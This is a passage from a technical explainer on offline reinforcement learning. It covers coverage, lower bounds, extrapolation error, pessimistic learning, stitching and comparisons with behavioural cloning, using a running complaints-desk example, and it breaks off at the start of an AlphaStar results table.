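The coverage coefficient measures this. Let d^π(x,a) be the share of its time that the target policy spends taking action a in state x, with later steps counting for less if the analyst discounts them, and let d^D(x,a) be the share of the data with that state and action. Then

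C_π = max over (x,a) of d^π(x,a)/d^D(x,a).

In the example, the target policy always takes action 1 and the logged data contain that action half the time, so the coefficient is 2 for sequences of any length. The upper bound on the IPS weights is 2^H. If the target policy visits a state-action pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

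Methods of this kind estimate Q(x,a), the expected total outcome of taking action a in state x and then following the target policy. They use the fact that Q equals the immediate outcome plus the expected (and possibly discounted) Q at the next step. For one such method, Jiang and Xie derive an error proportional to √(C_π log(|F|)/n), where F is the set of candidate functions for Q and n is the number of logged steps. The other factors in the error depend on the discounting but not on the number of possible sequences.

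Besides coverage, this guarantee requires a demanding property called *completeness*. F must contain not only the correct Q but also, for every candidate in F, the function obtained by looking one step ahead with that candidate. Without completeness, a standard method that repeatedly fits a new estimate of Q to one-step-ahead values computed from the previous estimate can diverge, even with infinite data and a one-parameter F that contains the correct Q. Enlarging F doesn't reliably help, because F must then also contain the one-step function for each added candidate.

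The coefficient can also be large. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a tree whose branches never rejoin, then with A actions and H steps there are A^H paths, and any dataset gives a coefficient of at least A^H for some policy. The analyst usually can't compute the coefficient, because d^π depends on which states the target policy would reach. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs good coverage of every candidate policy, though pessimistic methods relax this requirement.

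Hidden information can bring back exponential growth with sequence length. Suppose a customer's patience affects how each message is received, but the desk records only the stage of the complaint. Two complaints at the same recorded stage may have different prospects, depending on what the desk has already tried. The analyst can restore the Markov property by treating the entire history as the state. But then, as Jiang and Xie observe, the ratio of a history's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data is exactly the product of importance weights. Whether states help therefore depends on how much of the relevant information the desk records.

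### What no method can do with a fixed log

To test whether a better algorithm could remove the remaining conditions, researchers prove lower bounds. They construct problems that satisfy a given set of assumptions but on which every possible method fails. These results show that some problems satisfying the assumptions are hard, but others may be easier.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider data that cover features instead of individual states and actions. They assume that each state-action pair has d known features, that the Q function of every policy is a weighted sum of those features at every step, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. For a single step, ordinary regression would then succeed with a modest sample. For H steps, they prove that for some problem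 any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of any policy to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

The construction needs only two actions and a number of states proportional to dH. Each step has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. Because of its features, the special state's value must be √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. One of the actions in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the factor applies again at each step. At the last step, ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, which averages either 0 or (d/2)^(−H/2). The policy's value from the first special state is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

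With 20 features and 10 steps, the analyst must distinguish a fair coin from one whose average payoff is 0.00001, which takes on the order of ten billion tosses. The result shows that having the right features and data that cover them evenly is not enough. It does not rule out methods that assume completeness or whose data are close enough to what the target policy would produce.

The special states are missing from the data, so the coverage coefficient over states and actions is infinite, which could explain the failure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) removes that explanation by assuming much better data. In its first theorem, no policy at any step visits a state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the pair appears in the data. There are two actions and only two candidate functions, one of which is the correct Q for any given policy.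 Even so, any method with fewer than c·S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states and c is a constant, falls short of the best policy on some problem by a fixed fraction of the largest possible total reward.

Even the cube root of the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. A hundred yes-or-no variables define 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the cube root of that is about ten billion. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, the sample needed to choose between two candidates doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

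The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*: the data include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Real logs contain only states that some policy reached, so they prove a second theorem for data from a mixture of actual policies. With S states, a coverage ratio of at most C (where C ≥ 64) and discount factor γ, the number of samples needed is at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). Together, the theorems imply that when the number of states is very large, good coverage and a correct set of candidates are not enough for a general guarantee. Completeness or a stronger form of coverage can still provide one.

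Both papers take the coverage of the data as given. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether someone could get good coverage by choosing the logging policy well, if they must choose it before seeing any data and can't adapt it to the data later. There are S states, A actions and sequences of H steps, and the learner needs no model of Q. Even with the best such logging policy, finding a policy within ε of optimal takes on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² sequences in the worst case.

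A 20-stage combination lock shows where the exponential comes from. At each stage, one of two actions moves the lock forward and the other jams it. An active learner that sees its progress can work out the correct actions one stage at a time, so it needs at most a few dozen attempts. A logging policy fixed in advance can't adjust to what earlier attempts reveal. For any such policy, there is some combination that it completes at most about once in a million attempts.

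Having few states keeps the exponent small even when sequences are long. With two actions and 20 steps but only five states, A^min(S−1,H) is 16, and with one state, as in Jiang and Xie's example, it is 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider learning from passive data feasible when there are few states or the sequences are short. They also prove that starting from a near-optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential in the worst case. Yet most of the promising benchmark results they examined came from logs of a near-optimal policy with some noise added. They regard such data as unrealistic and warn that relying on them favours algorithms that exploit this way of collecting data.

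## What happens when a learner trusts its guesses about untried actions?

Suppose the complaints desk has twenty equally good versions of its apology letter, each of which resolves half of all complaints. It tries each version on ten customers and adopts the one that resolves the most complaints. Each letter's success rate in the trial is an unbiased estimate of 0.5. But the highest of the twenty results is 7.9 complaints out of ten on average, so the manager will expect the adopted letter to resolve about 79% of complaints when it actually resolves 50%.

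The estimate for a letter picked in advance would be too high as often as too low. Picking the letter with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high, and those based on few cases can be the furthest off. With 1,000 customers per letter, the winner's average would be only about 53%. A model's predictions for untried actions will also be too high in some cases and too low in others, so a learner that takes the action with the highest prediction tends to pick one whose prediction is too high.

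Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, split the resulting loss into three parts. Let π* be the best candidate policy and π̂ the one with the highest estimated value. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first part is the estimation error for a single policy, which is small if the log covers that policy well. The second can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The third is how much the learner overestimates the policy it chose. A "greedy" learner, which picks the policy with the highest estimate, needs accurate estimates for every candidate to keep this third part small, since a single badly covered policy may get the highest estimate by chance.

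### How Q-learning feeds errors back

In sequences of decisions, an overestimate at one step can also corrupt the estimates for earlier steps. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, estimates Q(x,a) on the assumption that the learner acts as well as possible after action a. For each logged step from x to a next state x′ with outcome r, it moves Q(x,a) towards the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(x′,a′),

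where γ discounts later outcomes. The maximum runs over all actions, including those that nobody took in x′. For those, Q(x′,a′) is a guess, and the maximum favours guesses that err upwards. The target passes the error on to Q(x,a), even if the log contains action a in state x many times, and from there to earlier states.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) bound how much such errors can grow in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. After each round of updates, the error is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the previous round's largest expected error at the next step. If each round adds an error of up to δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ = 0.99.

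An agent that can act corrects many of these mistakes by trying the actions it overrates, getting poor outcomes and lowering its estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that a learner with a fixed dataset never gets this correction. They use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a learner assigns to unseen pairs of states and actions. This error can arise because the data lack the pair, because a finite sample misrepresents where an action leads, or because training gives most weight to pairs that are common in the log but may be rare under the new policy.

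Their appendix shows that even data from an optimal policy can mislead a learner. The example has two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in the first state. The best policy takes action 1 there and action 0 in the second state, which leads back to the first. The data contain only those two steps. The learner estimates an action's value from logged uses of the same action in similar states. With γ = 0.99, it correctly values the two logged steps at about 50.3 and 49.7. But it has only one example of each action, so it also assigns 50.3 to action 1 in the second state. As a result, it takes action 1 there too and earns nothing.

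### Experiments with fixed data, 2018 to 2021

Three groups of researchers measured how badly the standard algorithms of the time coped with fixed data. Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and an algorithm called DDPG, and repeated each test with five random seeds. They trained new agents on three kinds of data:

- a million steps from the whole training run of another agent, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse;
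- the data of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents learned from the same steps but only one chose the actions;
- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three tests, the new agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. Even when the two learned side by side, the gap was large in every trial. The new agent's value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With expert data, the new agent soon switched to actions the expert didn't take, because it had extrapolated high values for them.

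Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative, but its estimated values were extremely large and positive, and a larger dataset didn't fix this. Ordinary algorithms often did well on data from a policy that acted at random. Random data contain all the actions, so the learner had less need to guess. These results suggest that the problem comes more from missing actions than from too little data.

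Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the side-by-side test into a method for separating the possible causes. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In the machine version, an active and a passive agent had the same kind of neural network, with different random starting values. Both agents trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions.

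Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. They tended to agree on the value of actions the active agent usually took, but agreed less on the value of other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

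To test whether feedback through the targets was the cause, the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on new data from the original. The copy's performance soon collapsed in most of the games tested. The collapse was just as severe when the copy only learned to predict the returns the original obtained, a task that involves no maximum and no feedback through the targets.

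Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that feedback amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. This revises the account of Kumar and colleagues, who treat feedback as a key source of instability. In the prediction test, the copy learned accurate values for the actions the original usually took and inaccurate ones for the rest. It then mostly took the action with the highest predicted value, which was enough to ruin its play.

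Several changes made the gap larger or smaller:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| More training on the same data | Worse |
| More random actions by the active agent | Better, relative to the active agent |
| A larger store of past data | Slower decline, but still a decline |
| Training only the last layer, with the other layers copied from the active agent | About as good as the active agent |
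| 10–20% of the data from its own actions | Much smaller gap |
| Half of the data from its own actions | No gap |

The researchers tentatively conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something restrains it. Their evidence comes mostly from one family of algorithms with a store of a million recent steps. They suspect that dataset size explains why other researchers had obtained strong results from fixed data by using all 200 million steps of a training run.

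### Choosing by the lower bound

One form of restraint is to judge each option by the worst value that remains plausible given the data. Suppose the complaints desk also telephoned three randomly chosen customers, and all three complaints were resolved. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the error bound for classifiers, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true success rate is above the observed rate minus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For δ = 0.05, this gives:

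| Action | Resolved | Observed rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 4,500 of 9,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Refund | 600 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Phone call | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Replacement | none | unknown | 0 |

A greedy learner picks phone calls, while a pessimistic learner picks refunds because they have the highest lower bound. Phone calls may well be better, but an action that works only half the time would still succeed in all three trials one time in eight. Hoeffding's bound is loose for so small a sample, but an exact calculation gives phone calls a lower bound of 0.37, still far below the 0.56 for refunds.

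The guarantee for pessimism takes three lines to prove. Let R(π) be a margin of error for each candidate policy, and suppose that every estimate V̂(π) is within R(π) of the true value. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). For any other candidate π′,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂)
≥ V̂(π′) − R(π′)
≥ V(π′) − 2R(π′).

The first and third lines hold because the true values lie within the margins, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The learner therefore does at most 2R(π′) worse than π′. This bound doesn't depend on the margins of any other candidates, so it holds however badly the log covers them.

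For a greedy learner, the same steps give R(π′) + R(π̂), which includes the margin of whatever policy it picks. At the desk, the margins must be somewhat wider than in the table for all of them to hold at once with 95% probability. They are 0.05 for refunds and 0.92 for phone calls. The pessimistic learner is then at most 0.10 worse than always refunding. The greedy learner's bound is 0.97, nearly the full range of outcomes.

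Jin and colleagues extend this argument to policies that choose case by case, without assuming any model of how outcomes depend on the situation. They use the doubly robust estimator and calculate R(π) from the known propensities. If the best policy's actions all have a propensity of at least C*, the pessimistic learner's loss is, with high probability, at most proportional to √(d/(C*n)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of cases and d measures how rich the set of candidate policies is. The comparable bound for greedy learning replaces C* with the smallest propensity of any action in any situation. At the desk, C* is 0.1, the propensity for refunds, and the smallest propensity is about 0.0003, for phone calls, so the greedy bound is about 18 times larger. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic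 factors.

The guarantee also holds for comparisons with policies other than the best one. If the log covers the best policy poorly but a nearly optimal one well, the learner will do almost as well as that nearly optimal policy.

The constants in the theorem are too large for the desk to use directly. For a choice among four fixed answers, the formula needs about 20 million cases to guarantee a loss of at most 0.10 relative to refunds, and with 10,000 cases it guarantees nothing. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used cross-validation to choose much smaller penalties. In one simulation with five actions, the best action made up 90% of the log and the runner-up 1%. The greedy learner sometimes missed the best action because its estimate for the runner-up was so noisy, and the pessimistic learner did better. When the log contained all five actions equally often, the two learners performed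 about the same. The pessimistic learner also did better on many of the 33 real classification datasets that the researchers converted into logs. But when the log rarely contained the best actions, both learners did poorly.

The method requires known propensities. It also rules out any policy that takes an unsupported action in even one logged case, by setting its estimated value to minus infinity. If every candidate takes such an action, the method can't choose between them. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) remove this limitation by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes. They can assign the worst possible outcome to cases where a policy takes an unsupported action, and they widen the margin by the share of such cases. A policy that sends replacements to 1% of customers and refunds to the rest gets an estimate of about 0.594,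 and its margin widens by 0.01. It remains a candidate but ranks slightly below refunds alone.

Wan and colleagues also extend the guarantee from average outcomes to many measures of risk, such as the average over the worst few per cent of cases. The guarantee still depends in the same way on the number of cases, the richness of the candidates and the coverage of the best policy. One version of their method fills gaps with a model's predictions instead of the worst outcome, but its margin includes the model's true error on the unsupported actions, which a learner can't calculate from the log.

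### Three remedies for unsupported actions

Sachdeva and colleagues tested several ways of handling actions with zero propensity. Their worst-case theorem shows why plain IPS isn't enough. In the proof, every supported action fails, with an outcome of 0, and every unsupported one succeeds, with an outcome of 1. IPS then gives every candidate an estimate of 0. The learner may therefore keep the logging policy, which has a value of 0, although another candidate has a value of D, the largest share of unsupported decisions that any candidate makes. The proof as written needs outcomes that are never negative. On a scale from −1 to 0, the reverse example works, in which every supported action succeeds and every unsupported one fails.

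They illustrate the theorem on that second scale with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unsupported actions in 60% of cases, and those actions always score −1. They contribute −0.6 to its value, but IPS leaves them out and estimates the policy's value at −0.1, so the two policies look equally good however large the log is.

The first remedy is to forbid unsupported actions and rescale the probabilities of the others. This removes the bias, but the learner can never choose a good action that the logging policy excluded. The system must also compute the logging policy's propensities at every new decision. After several rounds of learning, it must compute the propensities of every earlier policy too.

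The second option is to fill in a number for each missing outcome. This can be the lowest possible outcome, which is the cautious choice and what plain IPS uses when the scale starts at 0, or a model's prediction, as in the doubly robust estimator.

The third remedy allows every action but limits how often a policy may take unsupported ones. With a limit of 10%, the desk could consider a policy that sends replacements to 5% of customers, but not one that sends them to half. The learner can estimate a policy's share of unsupported actions from the average weight, and it enforces the limit by adding a constant to all logged outcomes. Because IPS is sensitive to such shifts, a larger constant favours policies that take fewer unsupported actions.

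The researchers compared the remedies on their logs of photographs and credit-card records. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The action was to choose a class, and the outcome was 1 if the choice was right. The logging policy was right 57% of the time. Each credit-card record has 28 features. The researchers treated 20 of them as the situation and the other eight as the outcomes of eight possible actions. They varied how many actions had zero propensity and averaged the results over five runs.

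Forbidding unsupported actions worked poorly, although it has no bias, and it gained the least from additional data. The researchers suspect that it often removed the best action. Predicting the missing outcomes with a model tended to work better than assuming the worst. The doubly robust estimator and the limit on unsupported actions both did well on the two datasets. When the researchers worsened the outcome model's predictions by giving it fewer input features, the methods that relied on it did much worse. The researchers recommend the limit on unsupported actions, which uses no outcome model and was unaffected.

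That remedy still needs a way to set the constant. The researchers compared several rules on held-out data, where the choice again depends on what one assumes about unsupported actions. Their own rule, MinSup, assumes that unsupported actions do about as well as the supported actions that the logging policy took least often. These are the results on the photographs:

| Share of actions unsupported | Constant chosen with all correct answers known | Chosen with MinSup | Chosen by assuming the worst |
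|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 69% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 77% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| 81% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 83.5% |

These figures must be accuracies, although the paper's caption labels them error rates. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so error rates of 84–88% would mean the policies had learned almost nothing. The figures are also highest where the rule has the most information and where the fewest actions are missing.

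Accuracy fell by only about four points as the unsupported share rose from 43% to 81%, probably in part because most of the removed actions were wrong answers. Sachdeva and colleagues removed the actions to which a partly trained classifier gave the lowest probabilities, and they expect real logging policies to avoid bad actions in the same way. If a log lacks an action because it was expensive or because nobody had thought of it, its absence doesn't suggest that it was bad.

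### Caution in sequential learning

Methods for sequences of decisions need restraint at every step, because each learning target involves choosing an action. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns which actions are common in the data for a given state and proposes several. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value (Q). BCQ trains two Q networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises states where they disagree. It amounts to behavioural cloning when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the adjustments become unlimited.

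BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the policy behind the data in all three tests with the simulated robots and in a fourth with noisy demonstrations. Behavioural cloning did better on pure expert data, as expected. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that with data from a single policy, existing methods of BCQ's kind failed to outperform that policy.

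Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, changes the learned values rather than restricting the choice of actions. Its training objective includes a term that lowers Q for actions the new policy favours and raises it for logged actions. If the learner keeps a separate value for each state and action, the term lowers each target by α(π(a|x)/π0(a|x) − 1), where α sets the penalty's strength. The ratio is the importance weight, so the reduction is largest for actions that the new policy takes often and the log rarely contains.

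Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, avoids using the value of any unlogged action during training. Instead of taking the maximum over all actions, it estimates a value towards the upper end of the logged actions' values, using a regression that penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Suppose the desk's 90% apologies have a Q of 0.50 and its 10% refunds a Q of 0.60. If the penalty for being too low is nine times as large, the regression gives 0.55, between the average of 0.51 and the maximum of 0.60. The calculation does not use the value of replacements. IQL then trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose Q exceeds this estimate.

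### The price of caution

Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the loss with two terms. As the learner considers policies further from the data, the term for estimation error grows and the term for the good policies it excludes shrinks. BCQ can exclude too many good policies. In their experiments with data from a random policy, it stayed close to random behaviour and did poorly, although the same data were good enough to learn a better policy. Their own method, BEAR, requires only that the new policy choose actions that appear with reasonable frequency in the data, and it can choose them more or less often than the logging policy did. BEAR did well on random, mediocre and expert data, though its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

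But a looser limit can't help with actions that hardly appear in the log. Suppose phone calls would resolve 90% of complaints. By always refunding, the desk then leaves 3,000 more complaints unresolved in every 10,000 than it would by calling. No result from three calls could have changed the decision, because even three successes give a lower bound of only 0.29. The desk would have needed eight calls, all successful, to raise the bound above that of refunds. Even with a 90% success rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is only 43%.

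More logging doesn't correct the mistake either. Once the desk always refunds, each new case narrows the margin for refunds, but the margin for phone calls stays as wide as it was after the third call. An agent that is free to experiment often tries the action with the highest plausible value instead. At the desk, that rule would favour phone calls and replacements, the two actions with the fewest cases in the log.

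## Can a policy learned only from logs beat the people or systems that produced them?

A policy learned only from logs can beat the people or systems that produced them, up to a limit that depends on what the log contains. The complaints desk resolves 51% of complaints with its own mixture of apologies and refunds. Always refunding would resolve about 60%, because it drops apologies, which work less well. The desk has already sent 1,000 refunds, so this policy doesn't rely on guesses about untried responses.

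We can call this route selection. In any situation x, the logging policy's average outcome is a weighted average over the actions it takes there. The best of those actions can't be worse than the average, so

Σₓ p(x) max over supported a of q(x,a) ≥ V(π0).

Choosing the best of the logging policy's actions in each situation improves on the logging policy unless, in every situation, all the actions that policy takes are equally good. If the logging policy always takes the same action in a given situation, there is only one action to choose from, so selection gains nothing.

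Selection can also produce a policy that nobody has followed. Suppose half of the desk's complaints concern late deliveries, where apologies resolve 70% and refunds 60%. The other half concern faulty goods, where apologies resolve 30% and refunds 60%. Overall, apologies still resolve 50% and refunds 60%, but apologising for late deliveries and refunding faulty goods would resolve 65%. The log contains about 4,500 apologies for late deliveries and 500 refunds for faulty goods.

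### Averaging away individual mistakes

A learner can sometimes beat its sources without being trained to get good outcomes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to continue the written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include the board position, the rules or the players' strength. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

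The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a network favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move about as often as its training players did. Near 0, it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. With a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

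For example, suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six poor moves at random, each 10% of the time. A learned policy that reproduces these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves. If the players instead made the same blunder the other 60% of the time, the second policy would always make that blunder.

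Zhang and colleagues prove that when all sources face the same situations equally often, a copy that reproduces the frequencies of their answers scores the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best source. They also prove that the copy can beat the best source when sampled at a low enough temperature, provided that always giving the most common answer scores higher than the best source does.

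The complaints desk doesn't meet that condition. Its most common answer is an apology, so a low-temperature copy would always apologise and resolve 50% of complaints, slightly fewer than the desk does. Averaging helps when people mostly know the right answer and make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

In the chess experiment, the gain came from a minority of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The researchers think the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to improve on its sources because stronger players vary less. In common positions, moves did become less varied as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, but with only three datasets, this is suggestive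 at most. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and believed something false about the rest, then trained a small language model on what these experts wrote. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy was close to the experts' at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the same right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

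Real misconceptions are often shared, so the researchers also simulated specialists, who know some topics and not others. A model can then outperform every specialist if people write more about what they know. With two experts, the one who is better on a question must also tend to comment on it more. The model doesn't need labels showing who the experts are, because the data already tend to contain more comments from the better expert on each question.

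### Joining good parts of different sequences

When a task has several steps, a learner can also combine one person's first step with another's second, which is called stitching. Suppose a job has two steps and is complete only if both succeed. Worker A's method succeeds at step one 90% of the time and at step two 30% of the time, and worker B's method has the reverse rates. Each worker completes 27% of jobs. Using A's method for step one and B's for step two would complete 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, although nobody has ever done a job that way.

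A policy that copies the logged decisions doesn't beat the people or systems that made them. Suppose each worker has logged 1,000 jobs, and the learner's input includes which step a job has reached but not who worked on it before.

| Policy | Success at step one | Success at step two | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all logged jobs | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| Copy only the completed jobs | 60% | 60% | 36% |
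| Use the better method at each step | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A policy trained to imitate all the jobs uses each method half the time at step one. At step two it mostly uses A's method, which is the worse one there, because 900 of the 1,200 jobs that reached that step were A's. Imitating only the 540 completed jobs helps a little, since half of those were B's.

The learner has to compare methods at each step instead of whole jobs. If it scored the step-one methods by how each worker's jobs ended, they would tie, because both workers completed 27% of their jobs. But if it first calculates that a job at step two has a 90% chance of completion with B's method, it can work backwards to step one. Starting with A's method gives an 81% chance of completion (0.9 × 0.9), and starting with B's gives 27% (0.3 × 0.9).

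This calculation treats all jobs that have passed step one as alike. Suppose A gets through step one by cutting corners, and B's method works on only 10% of the jobs A has started. The joined policy would then complete 9% of jobs, a third of what either worker completes alone. The log contains no job that A started and B finished, so it wouldn't show the problem directly. If it described half-finished jobs in detail, the analyst could at least see that A's look different from B's, and that the log therefore has no evidence about B's method on jobs like A's.

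Stitching therefore relies on the Markov property, like the other methods that count states instead of whole sequences.

### The ceiling

All these methods produce policies that take only actions the log contains, in situations where it contains them. Such a policy can do no better than the best policy the data cover. That limit is 81% for the two workers, three times what either achieves. For the complaints desk it is 60%, or 65% if the log also records the type of complaint. If replacements would resolve 90% of complaints, even the higher limit is at least 25 points below what is possible. If they would resolve 10%, no policy that chooses among the three answers could exceed the limit.

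So the best policy that can be learned from the log can outperform every individual logger and still be far worse than the best possible policy. The size of that gap can't be measured from the log.

With a limited log, coverage is a matter of degree. The joined policy uses B's method at step two in 90% of jobs, while the log contains that combination in 300 of 2,000 jobs, or 15%. The coverage coefficient, calculated step by step, is therefore 90/15, or 6. A coefficient of 6 weakens Jiang and Xie's guarantee for pessimistic learning about as much as losing five-sixths of the log would.

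The lower bounds for fixed logs show that coverage alone doesn't guarantee a learner will reach the ceiling. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists the conditions under which a manageable amount of data is enough. For example, covering a single good policy is enough if outcomes and transitions are both linear in known features.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the limit is most severe where good actions are rare in the data or missing from it. They add that if a cautious learner gives untried actions almost no probability, it may be slow to discover the good ones even once it can experiment. They therefore want learners that will keep learning after deployment to keep some probability on untried actions.

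### Why expert logs leave less to gain

Behavioural cloning is the obvious alternative to learning from outcomes. It is simpler, and it makes no guesses about the value of actions. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the guarantees for the two approaches. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of the best policy, S the number of states, H the effective number of steps and N the number of logged steps. If the total outcome of a sequence is at most 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

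cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N,
offline reinforcement learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N.

If the data come from the best policy itself, C* is 1 and the first term for cloning is zero. The researchers prove that no method can then improve on cloning in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The remaining loss comes from states that the log doesn't contain, and a method that learns from outcomes has no data on those states either.

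Small imperfections change the comparison when tasks are long. With C* = 1.01 and H = 100, the first term of the bound for cloning is 0.5, half the range of outcomes, and more data does not reduce it. The bound for offline reinforcement learning shrinks towards zero as the log grows. Both are upper bounds, so a clone may do better in practice than its bound guarantees.

The selection argument leads to the same conclusion. If every logger takes the same action in a situation, a learner has nothing to compare it with. Varied logs contain both better and worse choices, and the learner can use the recorded outcomes to tell them apart. Varied logs also show what happens after a mistake. A flawless demonstration contains no recoveries, so a policy trained to imitate it has no example to follow when an error puts it in a situation the demonstrator never faced.

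Kumar, Hong and colleagues identify one case in which outcomes help even with near-expert data. In many tasks, many different actions would work at most moments. For example, a robot crossing an open room can take many routes and needs a precise action only at the narrow doorway. A cloning algorithm tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices even in the open room. An algorithm that also learns from outcomes can choose any action that works there, and can do about as well as the clone at the doorway.

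They tested this on simulated robots that had to open drawers and grasp objects. The expert data came from a scripted controller, and the noisy data came from a noisy version of that controller and included failed attempts. To learn from outcomes, they used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions that the log rarely contains.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL without tuning, expert data | CQL with tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
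|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The cloning dataset and the noisy dataset used for CQL were the same size, so the large gap in success rates comes from both the method and the kind of data. Switching from cloning to tuned CQL on the same expert data accounts for the smaller part of the gap. The noisy data account for most of the rest, and they help most on the longest task. Without tuning, CQL was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. The researchers tuned CQL without new trials, but they credited cloning with its best result during training.

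When the data came from human experts controlling a simulated hand, the advantage largely disappeared. Tuned CQL scored 78% against cloning's 71% at hammering, 74% against 73% at turning a pen, and 79% against 86% at opening a door, with overlapping margins of error on all three tasks. Both methods failed completely at moving a ball to a target.

A learner that beats a clone may still do worse than the controller the clone copied. A clone that succeeds 14.5% of the time may be far worse than that controller, so the robot results show that outcomes and varied data are valuable, but they don't show that the learner beat the controller.

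### Thirty years of StarCraft

The largest test of this kind, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), used 1.4 million recorded human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and see only part of the map. The games total more than 30 years of play, all by players in the top 22% of the rankings. Coverage is still thin, because a player can choose among roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step.

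The researchers trained several agents from the recordings alone and rated them on the Elo scale, with one of the game's built-in opponents fixed at 1000:

| Agent | Elo rating |
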